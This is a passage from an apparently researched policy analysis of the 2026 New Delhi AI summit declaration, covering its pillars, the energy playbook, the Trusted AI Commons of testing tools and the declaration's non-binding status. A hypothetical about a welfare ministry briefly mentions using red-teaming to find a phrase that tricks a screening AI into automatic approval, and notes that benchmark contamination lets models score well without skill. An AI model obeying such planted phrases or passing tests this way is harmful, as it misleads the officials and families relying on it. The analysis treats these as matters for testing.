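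Chandrasekhar and Ávila conclude that poorer countries could do everything the declaration encourages and still lose out. They might spend scarce money on open data sets in their own languages, and foreign companies with far more compute might then train closed models on that data and sell the results back to them.

They also compare the declaration with recent trade agreements, such as those between the United States and India and between the EU and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. Those agreements oblige governments to let data flow freely and to protect trade secrets, while the declaration has no firm commitments on open source or the commons. Where the two conflict, governments will presumably follow the trade agreements because those are binding.

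Chandrasekhar and Ávila also object to the word "commons". A collection that anyone may copy is open, but they argue that a commons also needs rules that its users help to make, and some way for value to return to the people who maintain it. They want the people AI affects to have a role in governing any AI commons, alongside governments and companies. Their remedies include public funding for maintenance, as Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency provides, and licences that require companies to give something back, such as money or access to infrastructure.

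The worry about extraction applies more to MAITRI, whose plan includes releasing data sets, than to the case studies in the Impact Commons. An AI company would gain little from reading how much staff time a court needed to introduce transcription software. The point about governance does apply to the Impact Commons. Mittal and Singh, who are much friendlier to the project, make a similar point when they ask for a permanent institution, but they want it to keep the entries reliable, whereas Chandrasekhar and Ávila want to change who is in charge.

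Two days before their article, Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of open licences, had published an account of the summit that complicates their argument. Start-ups, researchers and governments in New Delhi complained repeatedly about a shortage of good local data, especially in the languages of the Global South. If communities keep their data closed to avoid exploitation, AI systems may represent them badly or not at all.

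Creative Commons calls this a false choice and wants open data with rules on its use. It thinks shared resources lack lasting organisations to look after them. Creative Commons hopes to be one of those organisations, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but the diagnosis fits both the Impact Commons and MAITRI.

South Centre is more positive about the declaration as a whole. It sees the text as a list of the Global South's priorities that negotiators can refine at the United Nations. In its view, the lack of firm commitments is less of a failing because the summit was only meant to set the agenda. That is a fair defence of the declaration, but nobody has made a commitment on open source, as Chandrasekhar and Ávila found.

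### The science network

In the fourth pillar, the endorsers recognise that removing "structural barriers" and making AI research infrastructure more widely available can help scientists everywhere use AI. IndiaAI warns more bluntly on the working group's page of the summit website that innovation could remain concentrated in a few places while everyone else stays a "dependent" user.

The page also lists limited reproducibility as a problem, which the declaration does not mention. A result is reproducible if another laboratory can repeat the work and get the same answer. This is often difficult with AI because the original team may have used private data, or a commercial model that the company has since changed.

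The science pillar works through the International Network of AI for Science Institutions, whose purpose is to help scientists use AI in their work. The network is separate from the UN's new scientific panel on AI, whose forty members review existing research on AI's risks and benefits. The pillar's working group met at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay on 8 January, six weeks before the summit. Press Information Bureau's *Conclave on AI for Science Sets the Agenda* (2026) called the meeting a key preparatory milestone.

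The declaration gives the network two tasks, to connect scientific communities and to "pool AI research capabilities". Pooling is harder than connecting people, because an institute has to let outsiders use computer time, data or engineers' attention that it could use itself. The declaration leaves the members to agree on who gets priority when the machines are busy, who pays for the electricity and who owns the results.

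It specifies that the pooling takes place "among participating institutions", so membership matters. By contrast, the Trusted AI Commons, in the security pillar, is a resource that "all can access". If the network's members are mainly well-equipped institutes in richer countries, it could worsen the concentration that worried the working group. South Centre's May summary of the summit's outcomes repeats the declaration's description of the network and lists no members. It also reports no pooled computers or data, though three months would have been quick for such an arrangement.

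Science is still a promising place to try. Physicists and astronomers have shared particle accelerators and telescopes across borders for decades, and many research jobs can wait a few hours for a machine in another country. Medical research is harder, because privacy laws often restrict where patients' data can go. Some techniques let researchers learn from such records without seeing them, but Tisné called the lack of innovation in this area "a complete tragedy".

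## What do the pillars on inclusion, skills and energy offer?

The last three pillars of the declaration cover whom AI reaches, how people learn to work with it, and how much energy it needs. A country with access to compute can still get little from AI if its people lack the skills to use it or its power grid can't support a data centre.

### The unnamed platform

The New Delhi Declaration states in its fifth pillar, Access for Social Empowerment, that AI can "uplift all sections of society" by giving individuals access to knowledge, services and opportunities. The pillar doesn't name any group that AI might leave behind, such as women, disabled people or speakers of minority languages.

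The working group behind the pillar was more worried. When it met at the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad in January, its main concern was who benefits from AI and who risks being left out, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Meet Debates Inclusion at IIT-H*. The declaration includes only the part about benefits.

The pillar also promises individuals access to "cross-border AI solutions", which presumably means AI products from other countries. That could help a small country that can't afford to build its own medical chatbot. It also suits governments that want their companies to sell AI abroad. CPPR mentions a United States export programme with this aim. The public drafting papers don't show who proposed the phrase.

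The endorsers then "take note of the development of" a platform for exchanging knowledge and "scalable practices". This wording implies that the platform was unfinished in February. In the earlier pillars, they take note of the Charter and the Global AI Impact Commons as things that already existed.

The platform sounds a lot like the Commons, which already collects uses of AI that others might copy. The difference, if there is one, is that the Commons holds written accounts, while a platform for exchange could put people in touch with each other. *From Dialogue to Deployment*, Kulkarni's (2026) article for the Indian nationalist weekly Organiser, counts more than 170 AI tools in six casebooks that India launched at the summit, covering fields such as gender empowerment and accessibility. For example, an education official who read about a tool for blind students could use the platform to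 ask its developers what it costs to maintain and what went wrong at first.

It is hard to tell whether the platform exists, partly because its name varies. IAPP's *Notes from Asia Pacific region* calls it the "AI for Social Empowerment Platform". IndiaAI's list of outcomes has no entry under that name, but it includes the Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, which 20 countries and UNICEF endorsed, according to CPPR.

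The Alliance is the only item on the list that fits the fifth pillar. Kulkarni also pairs it with the science network, calling both "institutional anchors" for their subjects. So most likely either the Alliance is the group of members and the platform is what they plan to run, or both names refer to the same thing. None of these accounts confirms either possibility.

The Alliance and the platform show little sign of activity so far. In March, two Indian officials presented the summit's main results on a government webcast. The National e-Governance Division's *'Ask Our Experts' Showcases Key Outcomes of India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a summary of the webcast, covers the Global AI Impact Commons, the Charter and the science network, but not the Alliance or the platform. The omission is weak evidence of inactivity, since the summary also leaves out the Trusted AI Commons.

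### Skills for an AI economy

Under the sixth pillar, Human Capital, the endorsers list seven ways to equip people for AI, including education, courses for public officials and better vocational training. They also want to raise public awareness of "AI capabilities". People need to know where AI fails as well as what it can do, although "AI literacy", a separate item on the list, could cover that.

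Google's plans for India show what such training might look like. According to Kulkarni, they include courses for 20 million public servants and support for more than 10,000 school workshops, which would reach 11 million students. The declaration does not specify who should teach, so a government can follow the pillar by letting a company that sells AI train the officials who buy it.

The pillar refers to a playbook and a set of principles called the Voluntary Guiding Principles for Skilling and Reskilling in the Age of AI. "Skilling" means teaching people who are new to a field, and "reskilling" means preparing existing workers for different jobs. Kulkarni calls the principles and the playbook "actionable frameworks" for governments, and CPPR calls the principles practical tools for responding to disruption at work, but neither gives an example of an action a government would take.

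CPPR counts 24 countries that endorsed the principles, Kulkarni counts 24 countries and international organisations, and India's paper to the ITU puts the number at 23 countries. The figures agree if 23 countries and one organisation endorsed the principles and CPPR counted the organisation as a country, a common mistake in counts of the declaration's endorsers.

The "playbook on AI workforce development" is almost certainly the Equitable AI Transitions Playbook, which India produced with the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's agency for work. Kulkarni lists that title beside the reskilling principles, where the declaration and IAPP list a workforce playbook, and no account mentions two playbooks on work. However, none of them explicitly identifies the two titles as the same document.

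The Central Bureau of Communication's *Mann ki Baat* (2026), an Indian government booklet, describes the ILO playbook as a roadmap for protecting workers' rights while industries adopt AI, but the title "workforce development" sounds more like a training manual. The working group's official aim, according to PIB, the Indian government's press office, was "equitable skilling and inclusive workforce transitions", but the declaration uses neither "equitable" nor "transition". Negotiators may have removed these words, as they seem to have removed "safe" and "inclusion", or a drafter may have wanted a plainer description.

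### Job losses and workers' protection

The words "job", "worker" and "unemployment" don't appear in the declaration. Its endorsers want to prepare people for "a future AI driven economy", but the declaration offers no help, such as income support, to those who lose their work in the transition. It also leaves out people who keep their jobs but have an AI system monitoring them.

Speakers at the summit did raise these subjects. At a session on 17 February, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, called for strong social protection as well as reskilling, according to New Kerala's *AI Era Demands Skills & Social Protection for Job Market Resilience* (2026). The National e-Governance Division's *Labour Market Resilience in Focus* records that participants in the same session discussed early signs that younger workers in occupations exposed to AI were under pressure.

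The trend among young workers is hard for a pillar built on training to address. A newly qualified programmer doesn't obviously need another course. If companies hire fewer beginners because AI does the simple tasks, the problem is a shortage of openings, and reskilling helps only if another occupation is hiring. People also need an income while they retrain.

Indian officials expect job losses to be limited. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, told the summit not to expect "a massive negative impact of AI on jobs" and predicted that AI would create many more roles, according to People Matters' *AI Impact Summit*. The officials on the March webcast conceded there might be "short-term disruptions" but expected new opportunities to follow, as they had with earlier technologies.

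If they are right, training is a sensible priority. But even then, the people who lose their jobs will not always get the new ones. A 55-year-old clerk in a small town may not be able to become a data engineer in Bengaluru. So the case for social protection doesn't depend on a pessimistic forecast about the total number of jobs.

The ILO's approach is broader than the pillar's. In June its head, Gilbert Houngbo, told the International Labour Conference in Geneva that the future of work would depend on policies, institutions and "social dialogue" as well as technology, according to Digital Watch's *ILO chief calls for human-centred AI governance at labour conference*. Social dialogue is the ILO's term for talks among governments, employers and workers' representatives. The declaration encourages countries to collaborate on reskilling but doesn't mention unions.

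The ILO also has a new convention on platform work, which is work people find through apps, such as driving and food delivery. An ILO session summary published by the ITU (2026) calls it an important milestone. ILO conventions bind the countries that ratify them. This one covers only part of the workforce, but algorithms already direct the work of the people it covers. The same summary recommends better protection for workers in AI's supply chain, which would include the people who label training data, and the declaration doesn't mention them either.

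The known follow-up to the human capital pillar has been limited to discussion. A UN webinar on AI and work, available on UN Web TV, discussed developments at the New Delhi summit, but no government is known to have used the playbook to change a policy.

### How much electricity does AI need?

In the last pillar, Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency, the endorsers recognise "the growing demands of AI on energy, infrastructure, and natural resources". This is one of the few problems the declaration names. Their answer is to develop AI systems that use energy more efficiently.

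The world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 415 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2024 and will need about 945 TWh in 2030, according to estimates in the Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency Working Group's *Playbook for Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure* (2026). AI accounted for 5–15% of the total in 2024, and the working group expects its share to reach 35–50% by 2030. AI's consumption would then rise from 21–62 TWh to 331–473 TWh, at least a fivefold increase.

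All data centres together use about 1.5% of the world's electricity. The strain on power supplies is mostly local because companies build data centres in clusters. In some rich countries, data centres use 10–20% of the national supply.

Greater efficiency may not reduce total energy use. The working group notes that large new AI data centres often use less energy per unit of computing than older ones, but far more overall because of their size. Cheaper computing also encourages people to use more of it, and the endorsers hope for this wider use, writing that affordable AI "may expand access". The declaration sets no goal for total energy consumption and does not contain the words "climate", "water" or "emissions".

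### The resilience principles

The pillar refers to voluntary guiding principles on resilient, innovative and efficient AI, which the endorsers recognise "would guide us" towards better systems. This wording is stronger than "take note of", and it is the only place in the declaration where they accept a document as a guide to their own conduct. According to Kulkarni, only 22 countries endorsed the principles separately, so about 70 of the declaration's endorsers accepted guidance from a document they had not separately endorsed.

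IAPP says the principles focus on energy-efficient AI and that the infrastructure playbook supports them. Neither IAPP nor Kulkarni reports a target or a disclosure rule in the principles.

The playbook has three principles of its own for choosing what to build. AI should produce enough economic and social value to justify the resources it uses, decisions should suit local conditions, and operators should get the most out of their existing machines before they expand. The American bank Citigroup did this last by running many "virtual" servers on each physical one, which raised the use of its machines from 5–10% of capacity to 40–50%.

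### The infrastructure playbook

The working group published the playbook under its own name and thanked the consultancy Dalberg for its support. Dalberg calls the playbook "Dalberg-authored" in *Can AI and climate resilience advance hand in hand*.

The playbook identifies two obstacles. One is a shortage of clean, reliable power. AI data centres need electricity 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year, but the output of wind and solar farms varies with the weather. A company can plan and build a very large data centre in three years or less, but connecting it to wind or solar power through the grid can take a decade.

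The other obstacle is location. Companies like to build data centres near cities, where their customers are and where water may already be short. About 43% of data centres are in areas of high water stress.

The working group offers 24 solutions, from choosing smaller models to heating homes with waste heat from servers. Some need no new buildings. For example, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory limited how much power their hardware could draw, which cut energy use by 12–15% and made the work take only about 3% longer.

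Small models can save much more energy when the task is narrow. In one comparison in the playbook, they used 15 to 37 times less energy than large language models to summarise, translate or answer questions. One of the playbook's case studies is Darli AI, a tool from the Ghanaian company Farmline that advises farmers on weather and crop disease. It works in 27 languages, and farmers can reach it by WhatsApp, text message or phone. The social empowerment pillar has no examples, and Darli AI would have been a good one.

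The playbook divides countries into four types and leaves governments to decide which description fits them:

| Type of country | Clean, reliable power | Capital, skills, land and water | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Energy Accelerators | Limited | Strong | Use demand from data centres to help finance clean power and better grids |
| AI Scalers | Strong | Strong | Expand AI in step with the supply of clean power |
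| Clean Power Players | Abundant | Limited | Attract data centres, but make sure the country benefits |
| AI Foundation Builders | Limited | Limited | Start with AI services and small models while building skills and infrastructure |

The advice to AI Foundation Builders, which would include many of the poorest countries, is in tension with the first pillar, in which the endorsers want every country to be able to develop AI as well as use it. The working group advises these countries to do their heavy training on cloud services or regional supercomputers abroad and to run the finished models at home. This is realistic for a country that can't yet keep its hospitals supplied with electricity, but it leaves the country dependent on computers elsewhere for some time. The working group acknowledges the risk of becoming locked in to one supplier and recommends training officials to negotiate better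 contracts.

### Targets and disclosure

The playbook recommends several ways to measure resource use but sets no numerical target of its own. One measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy used for computing. A perfect score is 1, and cooling and other overheads raise it. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water a data centre uses per kilowatt-hour of computing, and a similar ratio measures carbon emissions.

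The playbook's targets are national ones that it cites as examples. A French law sets a PUE of 1.20 for the largest data centres by 2030. Singapore wants to reduce WUE from a median of 2.2 to 2.0.

Such ratios are useful for comparing two data centres, but they can't show whether a region has enough power or water for either. A company could double the size of its data centre, keep the PUE at 1.20 and use twice as much electricity. Local planners also need figures for total electricity and water use, which they can get only if operators disclose them.

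The working group proposes "standardised non-binding methods" for reporting energy use and emissions, and a public registry of data centres. It goes further with Clean Power Players, advising their governments to "require operators to report" their efficiency. The playbook's examples are also stricter than its general advice. They include the EU's rating scheme, under which data centres above 500 kilowatts must report their energy and water use every year.

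The playbook's own water figures show how useful better reporting could be. According to one passage, a typical large AI data centre uses 280 million litres a year. According to another, large data centres use up to 5 million gallons a day, or almost 7 billion litres a year if these are US gallons, which is about 25 times as much. The figures are compatible, since one is typical and the other is a maximum, but a town deciding whether to accept a new data centre would need to know which is closer to what that centre would use.

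At least one practical project relates to the resilience pillar. India launched a Resilient AI Challenge with partners including France and UNESCO to encourage AI that uses fewer resources. The National e-Governance Division's March summary describes the challenge's aim, but not its winners, any energy savings or whether entrants had to follow the guiding principles.

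## What is the Trusted AI Commons, and what does the security pillar say?

The declaration's third pillar, Secure and Trusted AI, has one paragraph on security and trust and another on the Trusted AI Commons, a planned collection of testing tools. It is the pillar about what can go wrong with AI, but it gives no examples. The words "risk", "harm", "misuse" and "safety" do not appear in the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs.

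### The wording of the pillar

The endorsers begin by calling "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation for building trust and getting the most benefit from the technology. A robust system keeps working when someone gives it unusual input or tries to break it. The reason they give for wanting such systems is that people use AI more when they trust it. They leave out the more basic reason that a faulty system can hurt people whether or not they trust it. Trust can even make the harm worse, since a patient who believes a faulty diagnostic tool is worse off than one who asks for a second opinion.

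The endorsers note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", which implies that governments don't yet understand AI security well enough. But they use the neutral word "aspects" where most writers would use "risks", and "potential" leaves open whether the problems exist.

Ministers had been blunter in July 2024, when the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy, met in the same city. In their declaration, GPAI (2024), they acknowledged "emerging risks and challenges", including some "related to safety and security and potential malicious uses". The word "potential" applies only to the malicious uses, and the ministers treat the risks themselves as real.

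The endorsers then recognise the importance of "security in AI systems". In computing, security usually means protection against attackers, who might steal a model's weights or tamper with its training data. It doesn't clearly cover harmful use of an intact system, or failures that no attacker caused. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gave examples of such failures in its outline for a session at the summit. An AI system that gives biased medical advice or invents legal precedents is unsafe to use even if nobody has "hacked" it. The word "trustworthy", which the pillar uses once, in its opening sentence, could cover these cases.

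The declaration next mentions "industry-led voluntary measures", acknowledging that the companies building AI have to do some of the work of securing it, but it does not specify who checks that they have. The summit's own example, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, has little to do with security. Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, signed these commitments, which cover statistics on how people use AI and tests in neglected languages. The language tests could expose some failures, but neither commitment deals with attackers or dangerous uses.

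"The adoption of technical solutions" is the least controversial item. It could include filters that block harmful requests or software that detects tampering. Technical solutions work best when people already agree on the goal. A test can reveal that a recruitment system gives women lower scores than equally qualified men, but somebody still has to decide whether the employer may keep using it.

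Last, the endorsers want "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". "Policy frameworks" can include binding laws, so the EU could endorse the phrase without giving up its AI Act, and "appropriate" lets a government with no such law decide that it needs none. The endorsers expect these frameworks to help innovation as well as the public, but set no such condition for the companies' voluntary measures. The sentence ends with "throughout the AI's lifecycle", which is broader than the rest of the pillar. It covers everything from design to retirement, including systems that go wrong years after a government buys them.

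Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" and described its agenda as "AI-industry approved", according to *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026), an AFP report published by Free Malaysia Today. "Generic" is a fair description of at least this pillar. The claim of industry approval is harder to prove. The best evidence for it in the text is the phrase "industry-led voluntary measures", especially as the pillar has no matching phrase about independent testing.

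### From "AI Safety Commons" to "Trusted AI Commons"

The summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, met at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras in Chennai on 10 and 11 December 2025. The Press Information Bureau (2025) announced that participants would look for ways to establish an "AI Safety Commons for the Global South". That name supports DGA Group's report that negotiators later renamed the project.

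*IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*, a page from the institute's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), lists a keynote on the "AI Safety Commons" by Peter Mattson, president of MLCommons, an industry group that runs widely used AI benchmarks. The organisers also planned a panel with speakers from the UK's AI Security Institute, the Indian company Infosys and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. People who test AI professionally were therefore involved early on.

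Before the summit, Abhishek Singh, the head of the government's IndiaAI programme, called the project a "Trust Commons", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety*. He listed it separately from the project that became the Global AI Impact Commons.

The ambition may have shrunk along with the name. In December, the Press Information Bureau described a need for frameworks that were "scalable, enforceable, and suited to diverse global contexts". The resulting Commons is voluntary and has nothing to enforce. Singh and colleagues see it more favourably. They think the working group's proposal kept India involved in international AI safety work, even though India did not press for the word "safety" in the declaration.

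### How the Commons would work

India published the design at the summit as the *Framework for the Trusted AI Commons*. According to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, the framework starts from the observation that countries broadly agree on the principles of responsible AI but can't all apply them. It attributes this to "limited mechanisms for implementation" and uneven access to resources, technical support and capable institutions. For example, most governments would accept that an AI system should treat people fairly, but far fewer employ someone who can measure whether it does.

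The OECD points out that many existing tools are proprietary or need a specialist to run them. Singh and colleagues add that evaluating AI models is expensive, and that often only big technology companies and state-backed institutes can do it.

The framework proposes an open, federated repository, in which resources can stay with the organisations that made them while a shared index helps users find them. This is cheaper than keeping everything in one place, and the people who know a tool best remain in charge of it. But the index depends on those people to maintain their tools. If a university closes the project behind a tool, its entry may lead to software that no longer works.

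CPPR lists five kinds of resource:

- Evaluation tools are programs that give an AI system a series of tasks and score its answers.
- Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks with agreed scoring, which let a buyer compare two systems.
- Red-teaming frameworks are methods for attacking a system on purpose, to find its weaknesses before somebody else does.
- Auditing instruments help an outsider examine how a developer built a system and how its owner uses it. They can be as simple as a list of the records to ask for.
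- Bias-mitigation methods reduce unfair differences in how a system treats groups of people, for instance by adding more examples of a neglected group to its training data.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026), which promotes open technology for development, gives examples of similar resources that already exist. They include simpleAudit, a framework for testing AI safety, and Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech in many languages. The French government's compar:IA lets people compare chatbots and aims to reduce the chatbots' linguistic and cultural biases.

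The framework lets each country take the resources it wants and use them under its own rules. CPPR emphasises that countries don't have to harmonise their laws first. Adapting a resource can still be hard work. An American medical benchmark translated into Swahili may still have too few questions about malaria. A fairness test that compares racial groups in the United States won't detect caste discrimination in India.

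Contributions are also voluntary, and the first known way to contribute was through the OECD. At the session on 17 February, the OECD and its partners invited developers to submit open-source tools for assessing the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI. The partners included Mozilla, the UK's AI Security Institute and the French AI company Mistral. Developers had until 31 March to submit. The OECD said it would add selected tools to its online catalogue and that the submissions would "inform" the Commons, which it called "forthcoming".

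The organisers therefore planned to select tools in some way, but neither the OECD's invitation nor CPPR's account describes a procedure for checking that a tool works. This matters because a bad test can be worse than none. For example, many developers train their models on text from the open web, and if that text includes a benchmark's answers, a model can score well without being good at the task. An official who found that benchmark in an international collection might reasonably assume that someone had ruled out this problem.

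India would host what CPPR calls a "light-touch" secretariat, a small office that keeps the project running. An informal steering group would meet twice a year, and volunteer networks would contribute resources. This arrangement may be enough to maintain an index, but it would leave little time to test the entries or help a government use them unless the volunteers did most of that work.

### Who endorsed the Commons?

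By the end of February 2026, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the Commons. CPPR names seven of the countries: Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Brazil and Japan had co-chaired the working group that wrote the framework.

Nigeria's presence on the list is surprising because it did not endorse the declaration. Its government was evidently willing to support at least one of the summit's projects by name, so it is unlikely to have rejected the summit as a whole. Slow paperwork or an objection to something specific in the declaration is a more plausible reason it did not endorse.

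The United States did the reverse. It endorsed the declaration, which recognises "the development of" the Commons, but did not endorse the Commons itself. Users may lose little, since American companies and universities can contribute tools without their government's approval, but the government's testing experts are less likely to take part.

### A ministry buys an AI system

CPPR gives public procurement as an example of where the Commons could help. It argues that shared benchmarks for checking the fairness of AI systems the government wants to buy would be "a real capacity gain" for a country like Nigeria or Tanzania.

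Suppose a welfare ministry wants to buy an AI system that screens applications for a cash grant. The supplier has promised that the system is accurate and fair. The ministry wants to check this before it signs, but the country has no public body that tests AI.

An official could start by looking in the Commons for advice on what to ask the supplier. Guidelines for this may later come from the Global South AI Safety Research Network, which a group of research organisations launched at the summit. Procurement guidelines are one of the network's five main projects, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*. The network also plans to work on multilingual benchmarks and evaluation methods.

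Next, the official could download an evaluation tool that compares error rates between groups. The ministry would have to provide the test data, such as 2,000 old applications from families it knows were eligible, half urban and half rural. If the system wrongly rejects 50 of the urban families and 150 of the rural ones, the error rates are 5% and 15%, so an eligible rural family is three times as likely to lose its grant.

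The ministry has now learned, at little cost, something that the supplier's brochure left out. With a red-teaming guide, it might find a different weakness, such as a phrase that applicants could add to their forms to get automatic approval. It could also find remedies in the Commons for the gap between town and country. The supplier might retrain the system on more rural applications, or the ministry might have an official review every rejection.

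The ministry would still need several things that the Commons doesn't provide:

- Staff. Somebody has to prepare the data, run the software and notice when a result makes no sense. The gap might come from missing documents in rural files, for example, and then retraining wouldn't fix it. Some remedies would also let through more families who aren't eligible, and it takes a public official, not a tool, to decide how many of those mistakes are acceptable.
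- Compute. A test with 2,000 applications needs very little. Automated red-teaming can take many thousands of attempts, and a ministry that wanted to run a large model on its own machines would need specialised chips. CPPR's list of resources has no hardware on it.
- Access to the system. The supplier could let the ministry send in applications and see the decisions, which is enough to measure error rates. The ministry couldn't inspect the training data that way, or be sure that it would receive the same version it had tested. It would need a contract that gave it the right to test the system before paying and again after every update. A small country may struggle to get those terms from a large foreign company.

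If the ministry buys the system and it wrongly rejects a family, the family has no remedy through the Commons. CPPR describes the Commons as establishing no liability, so the family couldn't rely on it to make India's secretariat or whoever wrote the test pay. The family would have to appeal to the ministry or go to court under national law. Whether the ministry could then recover money from the supplier would depend on the contract. A poorly designed test could weaken the ministry's claim, because the supplier could reply that the system had passed it.

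To deal with this, United Nations University's *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends requiring "responsibility maps" and redress mechanisms along the whole chain of people involved in AI systems that anyone may use and adapt. In the ministry's case, a responsibility map would record who maintains the test, who supplied the data and who approves the system for use. A redress mechanism would give the rejected family somewhere to complain. The Commons could ask for a map with each entry and remain voluntary. Redress is harder because a national authority has to be willing to provide it.

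### The guidance note on AI governance

The declaration also recognises the Commons' "voluntary guidance note". This is almost certainly the *Guidance Note on AI Governance*, the only title that fits in IndiaAI's list of summit outcomes. The list gives it its own entry beside the framework.

The note seems to have come from the same working group. According to IIT Madras (2025), the December meeting in Chennai had two subjects, the AI Safety Commons and "pathways to recommend AI governance guidelines". The two would complement each other. The welfare ministry could use a tool from the Commons to measure the gap between urban and rural applicants, but it would need governance advice to decide who should review the result and who has the authority to stop the purchase.

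It is unclear from the public discussion of the summit whether the note gives that kind of advice. CPPR explains the framework in some detail but does not mention the note, and the declaration describes it only as voluntary and connected to the Commons. The note is also easy to confuse with India's national AI governance plan of November 2025, which Basu (2026), in *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*, describes as a set of broad principles that is "thin on details". An international note is unlikely to be much more specific, since it has to suit governments with very different laws.

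### What existed by late 2026?

By the end of the summit, the Commons had a published framework, a list of supporters and at least one promise of material. Ministers from Singapore and South Korea chaired a meeting of GPAI's council in New Delhi on 20 February. Their summary, GPAI (2026), lists contributing to the Trusted AI Commons and adding open-source tools to the OECD's catalogue among GPAI's key projects.

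There is little public evidence of progress since the OECD's deadline at the end of March. In April, Singh and colleagues referred readers to a working website for the Global AI Impact Commons, but described the Trusted AI Commons only as a proposal from the working group. There is no known website, budget or list of contents for the Trusted AI Commons. The steering group should have met at least once by December if it kept to its schedule of two meetings a year, but there is no public record of a meeting.

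India has continued to build the kind of tools the Commons needs. In August, AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, and the company Josh Talks AI launched Voice of India, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). The platform evaluates AI systems on Indian languages, accents and dialects, as well as safety, cultural appropriateness and Indian legal reasoning. A Kenyan or Indonesian team could learn from its methods but would have to write its own questions. The working group's chair is also from IIT Madras, but that doesn't make the platform part of the Commons.

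### Does the Commons duplicate existing work?

As a list of tools, the Commons would largely repeat the OECD's online Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI. Developers anywhere can submit their work to the catalogue, and users can post accounts of their experience, linked to the tool they used. The welfare ministry could already look there for a fairness test.

The OECD and GPAI treat the two projects as partners, and the call for tools was meant to serve both. That avoids some duplicated work, but it also makes it harder to say what a second index would add. The Commons could probably add most by helping countries adapt tests to local needs. The OECD's members are mostly rich countries, while CPPR reports that the Commons is especially for countries with few resources. The Commons could collect local versions of tests and put officials in touch with people who have used them,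 which a general catalogue does less well.

India has backed similar projects before. During its G20 presidency in 2023, it launched a global repository of digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments. It has also promoted a cybersecurity portal at the United Nations. Basu finds the results of this "repository diplomacy" relatively modest so far, but acknowledges that the work is still in progress. Basu thinks such projects appeal to India because they raise its standing among developing countries without forcing it to take sides between the larger powers.

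Basu, who treats the two AI commons as a single project, also wants such collections to include problems and criticisms. Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh want much the same for the Impact Commons. For a bias test, that would mean recording the groups for which it fails to detect bias and where nobody has tried it.

The Commons overlaps less with the network of government institutes that test advanced AI. Governments formed that network in November 2024, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They work on the science of evaluation, including how to measure consistently what an advanced model can do. The Commons would give finished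 tools to people who may never have tested an AI system.

India is not on that list, although it has an AI Safety Institute, which works through a central hub and partner organisations. The Commons could connect the institutes with countries outside their network. Five of the seven endorsers that CPPR names (Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom) belong to the network, so they could add its methods to the Commons in a form that other governments can use. The Atlantic Council wants such institutes to develop common methods and work as an international network, because it thinks fragmented evaluation will leave confidence in AI fragmented.

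None of this would give the welfare ministry anyone to run the test. Singh and colleagues suggest that the Swiss hosts of the next summit open talks on an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would audit AI models independently and take local conditions into account. A ministry with no testing staff could ask this institution to test a model for it. The institution would cost far more than an index, and governments would have to agree on who pays and which models it may examine.

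## Does the declaration oblige anyone to do anything?

The New Delhi Declaration does not require its endorsers to add tests to the Trusted AI Commons, lend computers or retrain workers. It is not a treaty, so a government that ignored it would break no international law. It also contains few political promises that a government could break.

### What makes a text a treaty?

A treaty differs from a political declaration in that the governments behind it intended it to be legally binding, whatever its title. The International Court of Justice treated a "memorandum of understanding" between Somalia and Kenya as a treaty, although governments often use that title for texts they don't consider binding.

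The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, worked on the distinction between binding and non-binding agreements in 2026. It provisionally defines a non-binding agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such, does not create any rights or obligations" under international law (Santalova, 2026, *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*). Fife (2026) writes in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that a written statement by the participants that they don't mean to be bound is "normally sufficient" to show that an agreement is non-binding, unless another part of the text contradicts it. If they write nothing on the point, a lawyer has to work out their intention from all the evidence together, including how they adopted the text and how they behaved afterwards.

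Somewhat surprisingly, the declaration never describes itself as non-binding, so it needs the longer method. It uses the term three times, for the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, the Trusted AI Commons and some unspecified "guidelines and principles". The negotiators may have thought the declaration's own non-binding status too obvious to state.

The rest of the evidence leaves little doubt that the declaration is not legally binding. It has no provisions on signature, ratification, entry into force or disputes. The endorsers call themselves "participants". The Commission's drafters also chose that word for non-binding texts, because "parties" suggests a treaty. The EU formally approved the declaration as a non-binding instrument.

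Non-binding texts can still have legal consequences. Fife notes that they can help show how governments interpret a treaty they have joined, and that a country can give them force under its own law. The declaration is probably too general to be much use for either, but the documents it names are more usable. If a ministry writes a benchmark from the Trusted AI Commons into a contract, the supplier has to meet it, though the duty comes from the contract.

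### How the EU approved it

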